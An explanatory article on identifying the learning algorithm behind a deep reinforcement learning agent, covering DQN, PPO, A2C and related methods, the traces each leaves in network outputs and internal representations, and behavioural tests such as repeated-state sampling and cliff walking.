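# Identifying the learning algorithm behind a deep reinforcement learning agent from its behaviour

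## What deep reinforcement learning agents are and what an observer can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts, its environment changes, and a number called the reward measures how good the result was. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the part being adjusted is a neural network, which lets the agent work from inputs as large as a camera image. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists games, robotics, autonomous driving and energy management among the uses of deep reinforcement learning.

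Quite different algorithms can train an agent for the same task. After training, the developer ships only a network that turns inputs into actions, and people who encounter the agent see its actions but rarely its code. Algorithm identification means inferring from such observations which training algorithm produced the agent. Whether it can work depends on how the algorithms differ and how much the observer can see.

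### States, actions and rewards

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a convenient example. The agent moves a paddle up and down one edge of the screen to get the ball past its opponent. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced deep Q-learning on seven Atari games, including Pong. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) used Pong in one of the few direct experiments on algorithm identification.

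The state is the situation in which the agent must act. One still image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Strictly, this stack is an observation, a partial view of the game's true state, but much of the literature calls both "state". The action is one of six joystick commands, some of which move the paddle the same way. The reward is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 at every other step.

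A good move may pay off only much later, so the agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with distant rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 50 steps from now counts for about 0.61 of a point won now.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in a given state. It may give every action some probability, or assign all of it to one action. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward, discounted as above, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. If the ball is heading for the top of the screen and the paddle is at the bottom, "up" has a higher Q-value than "down". The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the Q-values in state $s$, weighted by the policy's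 probability of taking each action.

### Three families of algorithm

A value-based method learns Q-values and acts by picking the highest. The best-known is the deep Q-network, or DQN, whose network puts out one estimated Q-value per action. Training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action must equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An untrained network violates this condition nearly everywhere, and training reduces the squared violation:

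$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $s'$ for the next state and $\theta^-$ for an earlier copy of the weights, which the algorithm holds fixed while it computes the target. When the game ends there is no next state, so the target is $r$.

DQN also needs a replay buffer, which stores past experience, and epsilon-greedy exploration. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames in the buffer and trained on random batches of 32. Consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order, and storing them lets the agent use each step in many updates. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ instead of following its Q-values. In the 2013 experiments, $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Much of the data in the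 buffer therefore comes from older and more random versions of the agent. Off-policy algorithms such as DQN can learn from such data, while on-policy algorithms need data from the current policy.

A policy-gradient method does without Q-values and adjusts the policy directly. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the purest case. The agent plays, and the algorithm then changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta)$$

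where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable, and the return decides how far to go in that direction, or whether to go the opposite way. The weakness is easy to see in Pong. After a won point, every move before it becomes more likely, including the blunder that almost lost the rally. Chen and colleagues add that the algorithm has to wait for the end of an episode and can use each one only once. Subtracting a baseline from $R_t$, a number that depends on the state but not on the action, makes the updates much less noisy without biasing them.

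Actor-critic methods take that baseline from a second learned quantity. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the state value, and the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted estimates the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this form:

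$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \big(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}\big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic values the current position at 0.1 and the position five steps later at 0.5, and nobody scores in between. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the estimated advantage is about 0.38, so the move becomes more likely long before the rally ends. The critic learns by reducing the squared error between its prediction and the $k$-step return. The same work also added an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions, because training otherwise tended to settle too early on a policy that always did the same thing.

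### The algorithms that recur in the literature

The algorithm of the 2016 work is A3C, asynchronous advantage actor-critic, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send in their updates whenever they are ready. In A2C, the copies wait for one another. Most later members of the family try to limit how much a single update changes the policy. TRPO, trust region policy optimization, sets a hard limit on the change, measured as a divergence between the old and new action probabilities. *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, 2017) presents ACKTR, which applies a similar limit to both the actor and the critic, using an approximation to the curvature of the problem that takes little computation.

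PPO, proximal policy optimization, gets a similar effect by simpler means. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\kappa, 1+\kappa)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

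with a clipping range $\kappa$ of, say, 0.2. If the old policy took a good action with probability 0.25, the objective stops rising once the new policy reaches 0.30, and the incentive to go further disappears. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any clipping or penalty the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. PPO gathers fresh data, makes several passes over it and throws it away. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular on-policy algorithms.

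Two other actor-critic methods keep old data. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (Wang, Bapst and colleagues, 2016) introduced ACER, an off-policy counterpart of A3C. An older policy chose the actions in the replay buffer, so ACER weights each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. These weights can become very large, so ACER caps them and adds a term to correct the bias this introduces. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from a replay buffer, and it trains the agent to maximise its policy's entropy as well as reward.

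| Algorithm | What it learns | Does it reuse old data? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q-values | Yes, from a replay buffer |
| REINFORCE | Policy | No |
| A3C | Policy and state value | No |
| A2C | Policy and state value | No |
| TRPO | Policy, usually with a state value | No |
| PPO | Policy and state value | Only within the newest batch |
| ACKTR | Policy and state value | No |
| ACER | Policy and Q-values | Yes, alongside fresh data |
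| SAC | Policy and Q-values | Yes, from a replay buffer |

The labels overlap. PPO is a policy-gradient method, as Schulman and colleagues call it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice it also trains a value function, which makes it an actor-critic method too, and Chen and colleagues class it as one. They also use "algorithm family" for a single algorithm, such as PPO or ACER, while "family" here means one of the three broad groups.

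An agent's score is weak evidence of which of these algorithms trained it, so an observer has to look at how the agent plays. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, ACKTR agents averaged 20.9 points in Pong after 50 million steps and A2C agents averaged 19.9, against a maximum of 21 and a human level of 9.3. ACKTR reached the human level after 904 games and A2C after 4,768, but an observer can't see that difference in the finished agents. TRPO scored −1.2, but after only 10 million steps and with a smaller network, so a poor score may be due to short training as easily as to a particular algorithm.

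### What an observer may have

Access comes in steps, and results obtained at one step do not carry over to a lower one.

- Actions only. The observer has the sequence of commands but not the situations in which the agent gave them. Even this depends on the means of recording: a log of the joystick distinguishes six actions in Pong, while a film of the screen shows a paddle that goes up, goes down or stays put.
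- States and actions. The observer knows what the agent did and what it was responding to, and can compare two agents in like situations.
- Choice of starting conditions. The observer can run the agent repeatedly, from starting points of their own choosing, and need not wait for an informative situation to turn up.
- Action probabilities. The observer sees how the policy weighed the alternatives, including those it did not take. With a value-based agent the corresponding numbers would be Q-values.
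- Weights. The observer has the network itself and can compute anything that it computes.

Chen and colleagues place their observer in the middle of this range. The observer can run the agent in its normal environment and see states and actions, but doesn't see action probabilities or know the network, the training algorithm or its settings. Their formal argument gives the observer a little more access, by letting it pick states at random and feed them to the agent. In practice, showing the agent an arbitrary Pong screen requires control over its input, whereas anyone can start a new game.

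The type of action may narrow down the candidate algorithms. DQN has to compare a value for every available action, so it does not suit tasks with continuous actions such as a steering angle. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes value-based methods as strongest with discrete actions and policy-based methods as the natural choice for continuous control. Someone who watches a steering wheel turn smoothly can almost rule out plain DQN without building a classifier, though a developer may have divided the range of angles into many small steps.

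Research on attacks uses three terms for what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, a grey-box attacker knows the algorithm but not the weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither. A black-box attacker who identifies the algorithm therefore becomes a grey-box one. Usage varies, and Schott and colleagues call any attack without full knowledge "black-box", though they separate attacks that need the agent's action scores from those that need only the action it chose.

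### Who might be watching

A competitor wants an agent that performs as well as the original without paying for its development. To this end, the competitor tries to identify the original's learning algorithm and use it to train a copy. Chen and colleagues hold that the copy will be better if its training procedure matches the original's. In their example, the competitor places a robot in chosen surroundings and watches it.

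Wu, Wang and colleagues name five targets for an attacker who wants a deep reinforcement learning agent to fail: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Rewards matter during training, so an attacker facing a finished agent is more likely to target its observations, for example by falsifying the sensor readings of a controller in a power grid. The attacker wants to find the false reading that does the most damage.

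The simplest way for an auditor to check a supplier's account of how it trained an agent is to ask for the code and training records. Inferring the algorithm from the agent's behaviour is worth trying when the supplier refuses, or when the auditor has reason to doubt that the records belong to the agent in use.

An opponent in a game wants to predict the agent's next move, and the family of the agent's algorithm affects how easy that is. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will do the same thing whenever the same state recurs, so an opponent who has found the winning reply can use it again. Wang and colleagues give this determinism as a reason why deep Q-learning is of limited use in adversarial settings. But an opponent who can recreate the position doesn't need to know the algorithm, because trying the position twice is enough to see whether the agent repeats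 its move.

### Algorithm, identity and goal

These observers ask different questions, and the answers are easy to confuse. Algorithm identification is the task of determining which training algorithm produced an agent. An ownership fingerprint tests whether one agent is a copy of another particular agent, whatever its algorithm. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour to determine the agent's goal.

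Two Pong agents trained with PPO from different random starting weights share an algorithm and a goal, but neither is a copy of the other. A third agent trained with DQN on the same rewards shares only their goal. Another PPO agent, rewarded for long rallies instead of won points, has the same algorithm as the first two but a different goal. A company that suspects a rival of stealing its agent gains little from learning that the rival's agent was trained with PPO, since PPO is among the most common choices in the field. A mismatch does not clear the rival either, because the rival could have trained a copy with a different algorithm from the original's.

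### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an agent's input, chosen to make the agent act badly. In Pong, it might be a faint pattern over the whole screen, too weak for a person to notice, that makes the agent move the paddle down when the ball is going up. The pattern changes only the image the network receives, not the game. The attacker chooses it so that its effects on the network add up, which usually disrupts the agent far more than random noise of the same strength, whose effects largely cancel out.

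The basic recipe is the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the true input, $x'$ is the altered one, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that rises as the agent's choice gets worse from the agent's point of view. The suitable loss depends on the kind of agent. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction of a slight change that would raise the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly $\epsilon$, which is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ used in exploration. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all 28,224 inputs, so tiny changes to individual pixels can have a large combined effect.

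The method takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but the backward pass requires the weights, which most observers do not have. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient by querying the agent repeatedly. Schott and colleagues put the number of queries for a typical attack at hundreds to thousands. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on their own substitute agent and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target agent. The attacker must then decide how to train the substitute, and the target's algorithm is an obvious candidate.

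## What each algorithm leaves inside the trained agent

The developer ships only the trained network, so any trace of the learning algorithm must be in the network's shape or weights. To find such traces, researchers need agents that differ in little besides their algorithm.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides a collection of this kind, covering seven algorithms and 55 Atari games. The algorithms include DQN, two stronger variants of it (Ape-X and Rainbow), A2C, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent gather data for one central learner. The other two, evolution strategies (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA), are evolutionary and never compute a gradient through the network. ES tries thousands of random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that scored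 well, while the GA keeps the best 20 of 1,000 networks and mutates them.

Such and colleagues trained agents with five of the algorithms, running each at least three times per game from different random starting weights. They took the DQN and Rainbow agents from an earlier release, Dopamine, which offered only final versions. All seven algorithms take the same stack of four grey frames as input and use the same three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. The collection does not include PPO or TRPO.

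### The output layer

The plainest differences are at the output end. A DQN agent for Pong has six outputs, the Q-values of the six joystick commands.

Ape-X uses a dueling network, which splits the estimate into two streams. One stream puts out a single value for the state and the other puts out an advantage for each action. The network then adds them up:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

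Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Without the last term, the split would be arbitrary, because adding 1 to the value and subtracting 1 from every advantage would give the same Q-values.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists six improvements to DQN that Rainbow combines. One is learning a distribution over returns instead of only their mean, which Rainbow does with a method called C51. For each action, the network gives a probability to each of 51 possible returns, from very low to very high. Pong has six actions, so the network has 306 outputs. The agent averages each distribution to get an ordinary Q-value and picks the action with the highest one.

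A2C and IMPALA put out one score per action, plus one estimate of the state value. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, PPO and SAC agents usually output the mean and spread of a bell curve and draw the angle from it. The developer can instead remove the randomness and always use the mean. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested PPO agents with such deterministic actions on simulated robotics tasks.

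| Agent | Outputs | How it chooses | What the developer can delete after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 6 Q-values | Highest Q-value | Nothing in the network |
| Ape-X, Pong | 1 state value, 6 advantages | Highest Q-value | The value stream |
| Rainbow with C51, Pong | 306 probabilities | Highest average return | Nothing in the network |
| A2C or IMPALA, Pong | 6 action scores, 1 state value | Draw from the softmax, or highest score | The state value |
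| PPO or SAC, steering | Mean and spread, and a separate critic output | Draw from the curve, or its mean | The critic, and the spread if the agent always uses the mean |

The entry for Ape-X follows from the formula because the state value and the average advantage are the same for every action. The action with the highest advantage therefore also has the highest Q-value, so the agent would play identically without the value stream.

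Deleting a critic does not always remove its influence on the remaining weights. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the actor and the critic as two networks, and a separate critic can be deleted entirely. In the A2C and IMPALA agents of the Atari collection, however, the actor and critic share every layer except the last. The critic's errors helped set the weights in those shared layers, which the actor still uses after the critic's last layer is deleted.

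Counting the outputs of the complete network can often narrow down the algorithm. A six-action agent with 306 outputs, 51 for each action, almost certainly learned a distribution over returns. One with six outputs could be a DQN agent, an A2C agent without its value output, or the product of an evolutionary method. The size of the outputs then helps, because Q-values are forecasts of reward and, over many games, should roughly match the discounted rewards that follow. Action scores don't have to match any reward, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Counting outputs also can't separate PPO from SAC once the critics are gone, since both leave a mean and a spread.

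### The action gap

The action gap is the difference between the scores of the best and second-best actions in a state. There are reasons to expect it to be small in a value-based agent and large in a policy-gradient agent, even when both play equally well.

DQN's training reduces the Bellman error, which is lowest when the Q-values are accurate. Accurate Q-values are often close together, because one poor move usually lowers the total reward only slightly if the agent plays well afterwards. If the best action in some state is worth 10.2 and the discount factor is 0.99, an action that wastes one step and has no other consequence delays the same rewards by one step, so it is worth 0.99 × 10.2, or about 10.1. An action that wastes three steps is worth about 9.9. A perfectly trained network would output 10.2, 10.1 and 9.9, and any training that pushed the first number further from the others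 would make the network less accurate.

A DQN agent doesn't use softmax, but applying it to these Q-values puts them on the same scale as a policy's action scores and gives probabilities of about 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. A policy-gradient agent facing the same choice might have action scores of 4, 1 and 0, which give about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Both sets of numbers are illustrative.

A policy gradient widens the gap because of how it acts on the scores. Averaged over the actions that the policy takes, the push on the score of action $a$ is

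$$\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

and an action that is better than the policy's average always has a positive advantage. Take the true values above, and a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. Its average value is about 10.08, so the best action has an advantage of 0.12 and its score gets a push of about 0.045. By the time the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, the average has risen to 10.19 and the push has fallen to about 0.009. It is weaker but still positive, so with exact gradients the gap would go on growing ever more slowly. The gap in a policy-gradient agent's scores therefore depends on how long training has favoured one action, as well as on how much better that action is.

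An entropy bonus limits the gap between scores. If $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and the Q-values stay fixed, the best policy for a single state has score gaps equal to the Q-value gaps divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy in the example settles at probabilities of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, which are the softmax of the Q-values. The A2C and IMPALA agents of Such and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$. At that setting, a difference of 0.1 in value allows a score gap of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the bonus would have little effect in this example. It matters more when rewards are smaller or the actions are closer in value.

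The DQN half of this argument comes from Sun and colleagues. They point out that Bellman error gives an agent no incentive to separate the values of different actions, whereas the cross-entropy loss used for image classifiers pushes the score of the correct label above the rest. Their supporting experiment compared how easily small deliberate changes to the input altered the outputs of a DQN agent and an image classifier. It included no policy-gradient agent, so the extension to policy gradients rests on the mathematics, in which the policy-gradient update is the cross-entropy update for the chosen action multiplied by that action's advantage.

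The raw size of the gap is also a poor guide when two agents use different scales. If the developer multiplies every reward by 10, the Q-values in the example become 102, 101 and 99, and their softmax becomes 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, although the best policy stays the same. Whether a disturbance changes the agent's action depends on the size of the gap relative to how far the scores move when the input changes. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the two networks they compare are about equally sensitive to their inputs.

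### How accurate the critic is

Policy-gradient agents often also contain value estimates, in the critic, but these can be quite inaccurate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the value networks of PPO and TRPO agents on simulated robotics tasks. The networks fitted their training targets well, including on unseen data. But each target was the previous network's estimate plus an estimated advantage, so a network could match it closely and still be wrong about the returns the agent collected. On a task where a two-legged figure learns to walk, the predicted returns were off by about 50%.

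The critic was still useful, since agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A more accurate value function would have reduced the noise in the policy's updates further, but even an inaccurate baseline leaves them unbiased, so a policy-gradient method can work with a poor critic. DQN is more sensitive to errors because it chooses actions directly from its Q-values. In the example above, an error of 0.1 would be enough to make it choose the second-best action.

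Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO on one maze and also found that DQN's learned values were closer to the true ones than those of PPO's critic. An auditor who finds a critic in a supplier's network therefore shouldn't rely on its output to predict how well the agent will do.

### How the hidden layers group states

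Halvagal and colleagues also compared the layers between input and output, to see which states produce similar activations in a network. Two states may be alike because they call for the same action or because they are equivalent in the structure of the task.

A grid of four cells shows the difference. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the top right. The agent should go right from the top left cell and up from the bottom right cell, but these two cells are mirror images across the diagonal from start to goal. Swapping the two cells, and swapping "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", leaves the task unchanged. A mapping that merges such states is called an MDP homomorphism, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.

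The maze in the main experiment had six successive two-way choices. The DQN and PPO networks were identical up to their outputs, and both learned to solve the maze. In the trained DQN network, structurally equivalent states produced more similar activations than states that only shared a best action. PPO showed the reverse pattern. Only 5% of the pairs of states with the same best action were also structurally equivalent, so structural equivalence can't explain PPO's pattern.

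This fits the two algorithms' objectives. Equivalent states have equal values, so a network that predicts values can represent them in the same way, whereas a policy only has to select an action. In this maze, grouping states by value and by structure gives the same groups, so the result may show only that DQN's hidden layers encode value.

The cause could also be DQN's replay buffer. To separate the two explanations, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA on a smaller maze. Deep SARSA learns Q-values as DQN does, but only from the current policy's data. Its network grouped states as DQN's did, which suggests that the objective is the cause. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reaches a similar view by comparing PPO with PQN, another value-based method that has no replay buffer. It offers this only as a hypothesis, since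 PPO and PQN also differ in other ways.

The pattern is less clear outside the maze. In Pong, DQN's activations were only slightly more similar for mirrored screens than for random pairs, and PPO's grouping by action appeared only in the last layers. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both networks grouped states by action, though only DQN also showed extra similarity between mirrored states. The main maze result comes from one trained network per algorithm, so it gives little idea of how much two DQN networks would differ. The method remains untested as a way to identify an unknown agent's algorithm, and it requires access to the network's activations.

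### What the network picks out of the image

The first convolutional layer is the easiest to inspect, because its weights connect directly to pixels. In the Atari collection, the filters of the gradient-trained agents sometimes resembled edge detectors, though less crisp than those of networks trained on photographs. The evolutionary agents' filters were less regular, even in games where these agents scored competitively. The filters also depend on whether training succeeded. In Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn, their filters looked closer to random.

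Such and colleagues also compared the size of the filter weights attached to each of the four input frames. In DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C, the weights on the current frame were larger than those on the three older frames. ES and GA showed no such pattern. The lack of a penalty on large weights can't explain the difference between the two groups, because ES training included one. Both measures distinguish agents trained by gradients from evolved ones, but not value-based methods from policy-gradient methods.

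Some neurons responded to particular objects or events on the screen. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and has to surface for oxygen, one neuron in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent responded to the submarine and tracked its position. A filter in a Rainbow agent responded to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter when oxygen is low and the submarine just before oxygen runs out. Such and colleagues found no comparable specialised neuron in the ES and GA agents, whose activity seemed more spread out. This evidence comes from individual agents, and nobody has shown that an A2C agent lacks such neurons, so it is of little use for identifying the algorithm.

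*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on what networks use. The researchers trained ten agents with each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that learns a distribution over returns. All had the same architecture and played Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. The researchers traced each network's output back to the pixels that contributed to it, then added up the contributions by object, such as the ball or the paddle, to get a profile of how much each object contributed.

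In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different ones. Separation between the algorithms ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the bricks made up about 60% of the profile for DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% for A2C and PPO. Skill doesn't explain this difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

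Methods for tracing outputs back to pixels can mislead or disagree with each other, so Beylier and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three other methods. They got the same result. They also tested the result by having the agents play with bricks of a different colour. DQN and QR-DQN failed almost completely, while A2C and PPO played as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which counted for little in any profile, had no measurable effect on any of the four.

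This is the most promising internal difference for identification, because an observer who can alter the picture could detect it from the score alone. But the experiment used one set of training settings for each algorithm, and Beylier and colleagues count those settings as part of the algorithm. They attribute some of the difference in Breakout to the replay buffer, so a DQN agent with an unusual buffer might have a different profile from the DQN agents in the experiment. Deep SARSA's behaviour in the maze suggested that data collection mattered little, but the two results concern different measurements in different tasks, so both may be right.

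### Noise in the observations and in the weights

If value-based agents have smaller action gaps, random noise in the input should change their choices more often. Such et al. added increasing amounts of noise to the observations in a subset of 13 games and recorded how far each agent's score fell. Agents that represent a policy directly, including the evolutionary ones, lost a smaller share of their noise-free score than value-based agents did.

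The value-based agents also scored higher before the disturbance, as Such and colleagues caution. An agent whose high score depends on precise play has more to lose from the same disturbance, so the steeper fall may reflect skill rather than action gaps. The collection includes agents saved when they reached human-level scores, which would allow a comparison at equal skill, but Such and colleagues left that for later work. The colour test in Breakout avoids the problem for QR-DQN, which matched the scores of A2C and PPO. However, that test changes one object systematically, so it gives little evidence about noise over the whole screen.

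In a second test, Such and colleagues added noise to the weights of the convolutional layers, the part all seven algorithms have in common. They had thought the evolutionary agents might hold up best, since those algorithms work by disturbing the weights. A2C and IMPALA did better, though Such and colleagues saw no indisputable trend. They left three games out of the comparisons with each algorithm's own score because at least one algorithm played them worse than random even without noise. The test does not measure vulnerability to deliberate perturbations.

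## How the algorithm shows in what the agent does

An observer who sees only states and actions can't count a network's outputs or inspect its filters, so any sign of the algorithm has to be in the agent's choices. Chen and colleagues assume that agents trained on the same task with different algorithms behave quite differently. This is plausible because algorithms differ in how much randomness they leave in the finished policy and in how they account for exploration during training. But the reward function, the agent's skill and the way the developer runs the finished network also affect behaviour, and can hide the algorithm's effect or produce a similar one.

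### Showing the agent the same state repeatedly

A DQN agent without random exploration takes the same action every time it sees the same state, while a PPO or A2C agent that samples actions from its policy may not. An observer who can choose the starting conditions can therefore show the agent one state many times and check whether its action varies.

Suppose the policy gives its top action a probability of 0.9. The probability of seeing that action 20 times in a row is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so the observer will usually see at least one different action. If the top action has a probability of 0.99, the probability of 20 identical actions rises to 0.82, and the observer needs 299 repetitions to bring it below 5%. A quicker test uses a state where the top action is less probable, perhaps one where the ball is far away and the next move matters little. If the top action has a probability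 of 0.6, a run of 20 occurs about once in 27,000 tests.

The main weakness of the test is that the developer decides how to run the finished network. According to *Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds*, developers commonly train a stochastic policy and then deploy it by always taking the most probable action. A PPO agent run this way chooses actions as consistently as a DQN agent. A DQN agent can also vary its actions if the developer leaves some random exploration on. The exploration rate is an ordinary agent setting in *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*, part of the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the top action has a probability of $1 - 0.05 \times 5/6$, or about 0.958, because the random draw sometimes selects it too.

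| How the agent runs | Probability of the top action | Probability of 20 identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, always the highest Q-value | 1 | 1 |
| DQN, six actions, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.958 | 0.43 |
| DQN, six actions, $\epsilon = 0.12$ | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| PPO, drawn from a policy with a clear favourite | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| PPO, drawn from a nearly certain policy | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| PPO, always the top action | 1 | 1 |

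At $\epsilon = 0.12$, the DQN agent picks its top action with probability 0.9, the same as the PPO agent. An observer might still tell them apart with many more repetitions in several states. Epsilon-greedy exploration gives each of the other five actions a probability of 0.02 in every state, however bad the action is. A learned policy's randomness usually varies between states and favours the better alternatives. If an agent moves away from an easy ball as often as it departs from its top action when the choice is harmless, it is probably exploring at random. This comparison doesn't help if both agents run deterministically.

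In some tasks the developer has a reason to keep the randomness. RLlib, another reinforcement learning library, warns in its settings that the best policy a policy-gradient algorithm finds may be stochastic, and that an agent with exploration switched off will not use it. A user quotes this warning in a software forum question, *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best policy plays each move a third of the time, and an opponent who notices that an agent always makes the same move can beat it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which tests agents in small grid environments, includes a task whose rooms may hold a friend, a foe or neither. A2C settled on a stochastic policy that was almost optimal in every room. The repeated-state test is more informative in tasks like these, because running the policy deterministically would lower the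 agent's score.

*Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) reports that agents trained on a combined model of the economy and the climate learned significantly different policies depending on the algorithm. It suggests that softmax outputs and the entropy bonus make it harder for PPO than for DQN to settle on a single action, which would be a problem where the best policy is to repeat one action. This is a hypothesis about the results, and the experiment did not isolate the effect.

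### Exploration during training

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows how exploration can change the route an agent learns. The agent crosses a grid 12 cells wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a detour along the top row takes 17.

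Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, updates its Q-values by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

SARSA replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent really takes next, even if that action is a random one.

Suppose both agents act at random on 10% of steps. In each cell along the edge, one of the four directions leads off the cliff, so the agent has a 0.025 chance of a random fall. The expected loss is 2.5 points per cell, or about 25 points over the whole edge, compared with 4 points for the detour. SARSA's Q-values include this loss, so the agent learns the safer detour. Q-learning's target always uses the best next action, which is never a step off the cliff, so its values don't include the risk of a random fall. The Q-learning agent learns the shorter route along the edge but sometimes falls while exploring,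 so it collects less reward during training than the SARSA agent.

The agents' final behaviour depends on how exploration ends. If the developer trains both agents at 10% and then switches exploration off, the Q-learning agent walks along the edge and now scores higher than the SARSA agent, which still takes its detour. If the developer instead lowers the exploration rate gradually during training, the expected loss at the edge also shrinks. Below a rate of roughly 0.8%, this loss is smaller than the penalty for the two extra steps needed to walk one row further up. With enough further training, SARSA also learns the route along the edge, and an observer can no longer identify the algorithm from the route.

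*AI Safety Gridworlds* found a similar contrast in deep agents. In one environment the agent can pass through a cell of whisky, which raises its exploration rate and makes its later moves mostly random. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, drank the whisky and so scored lower. The same agent with a SARSA update learned to avoid it. As at the cliff, the two behave differently because Q-learning's maximum leaves out the random moves that will follow. Lowering the exploration rate can't hide the difference here, because the whisky raises it again.

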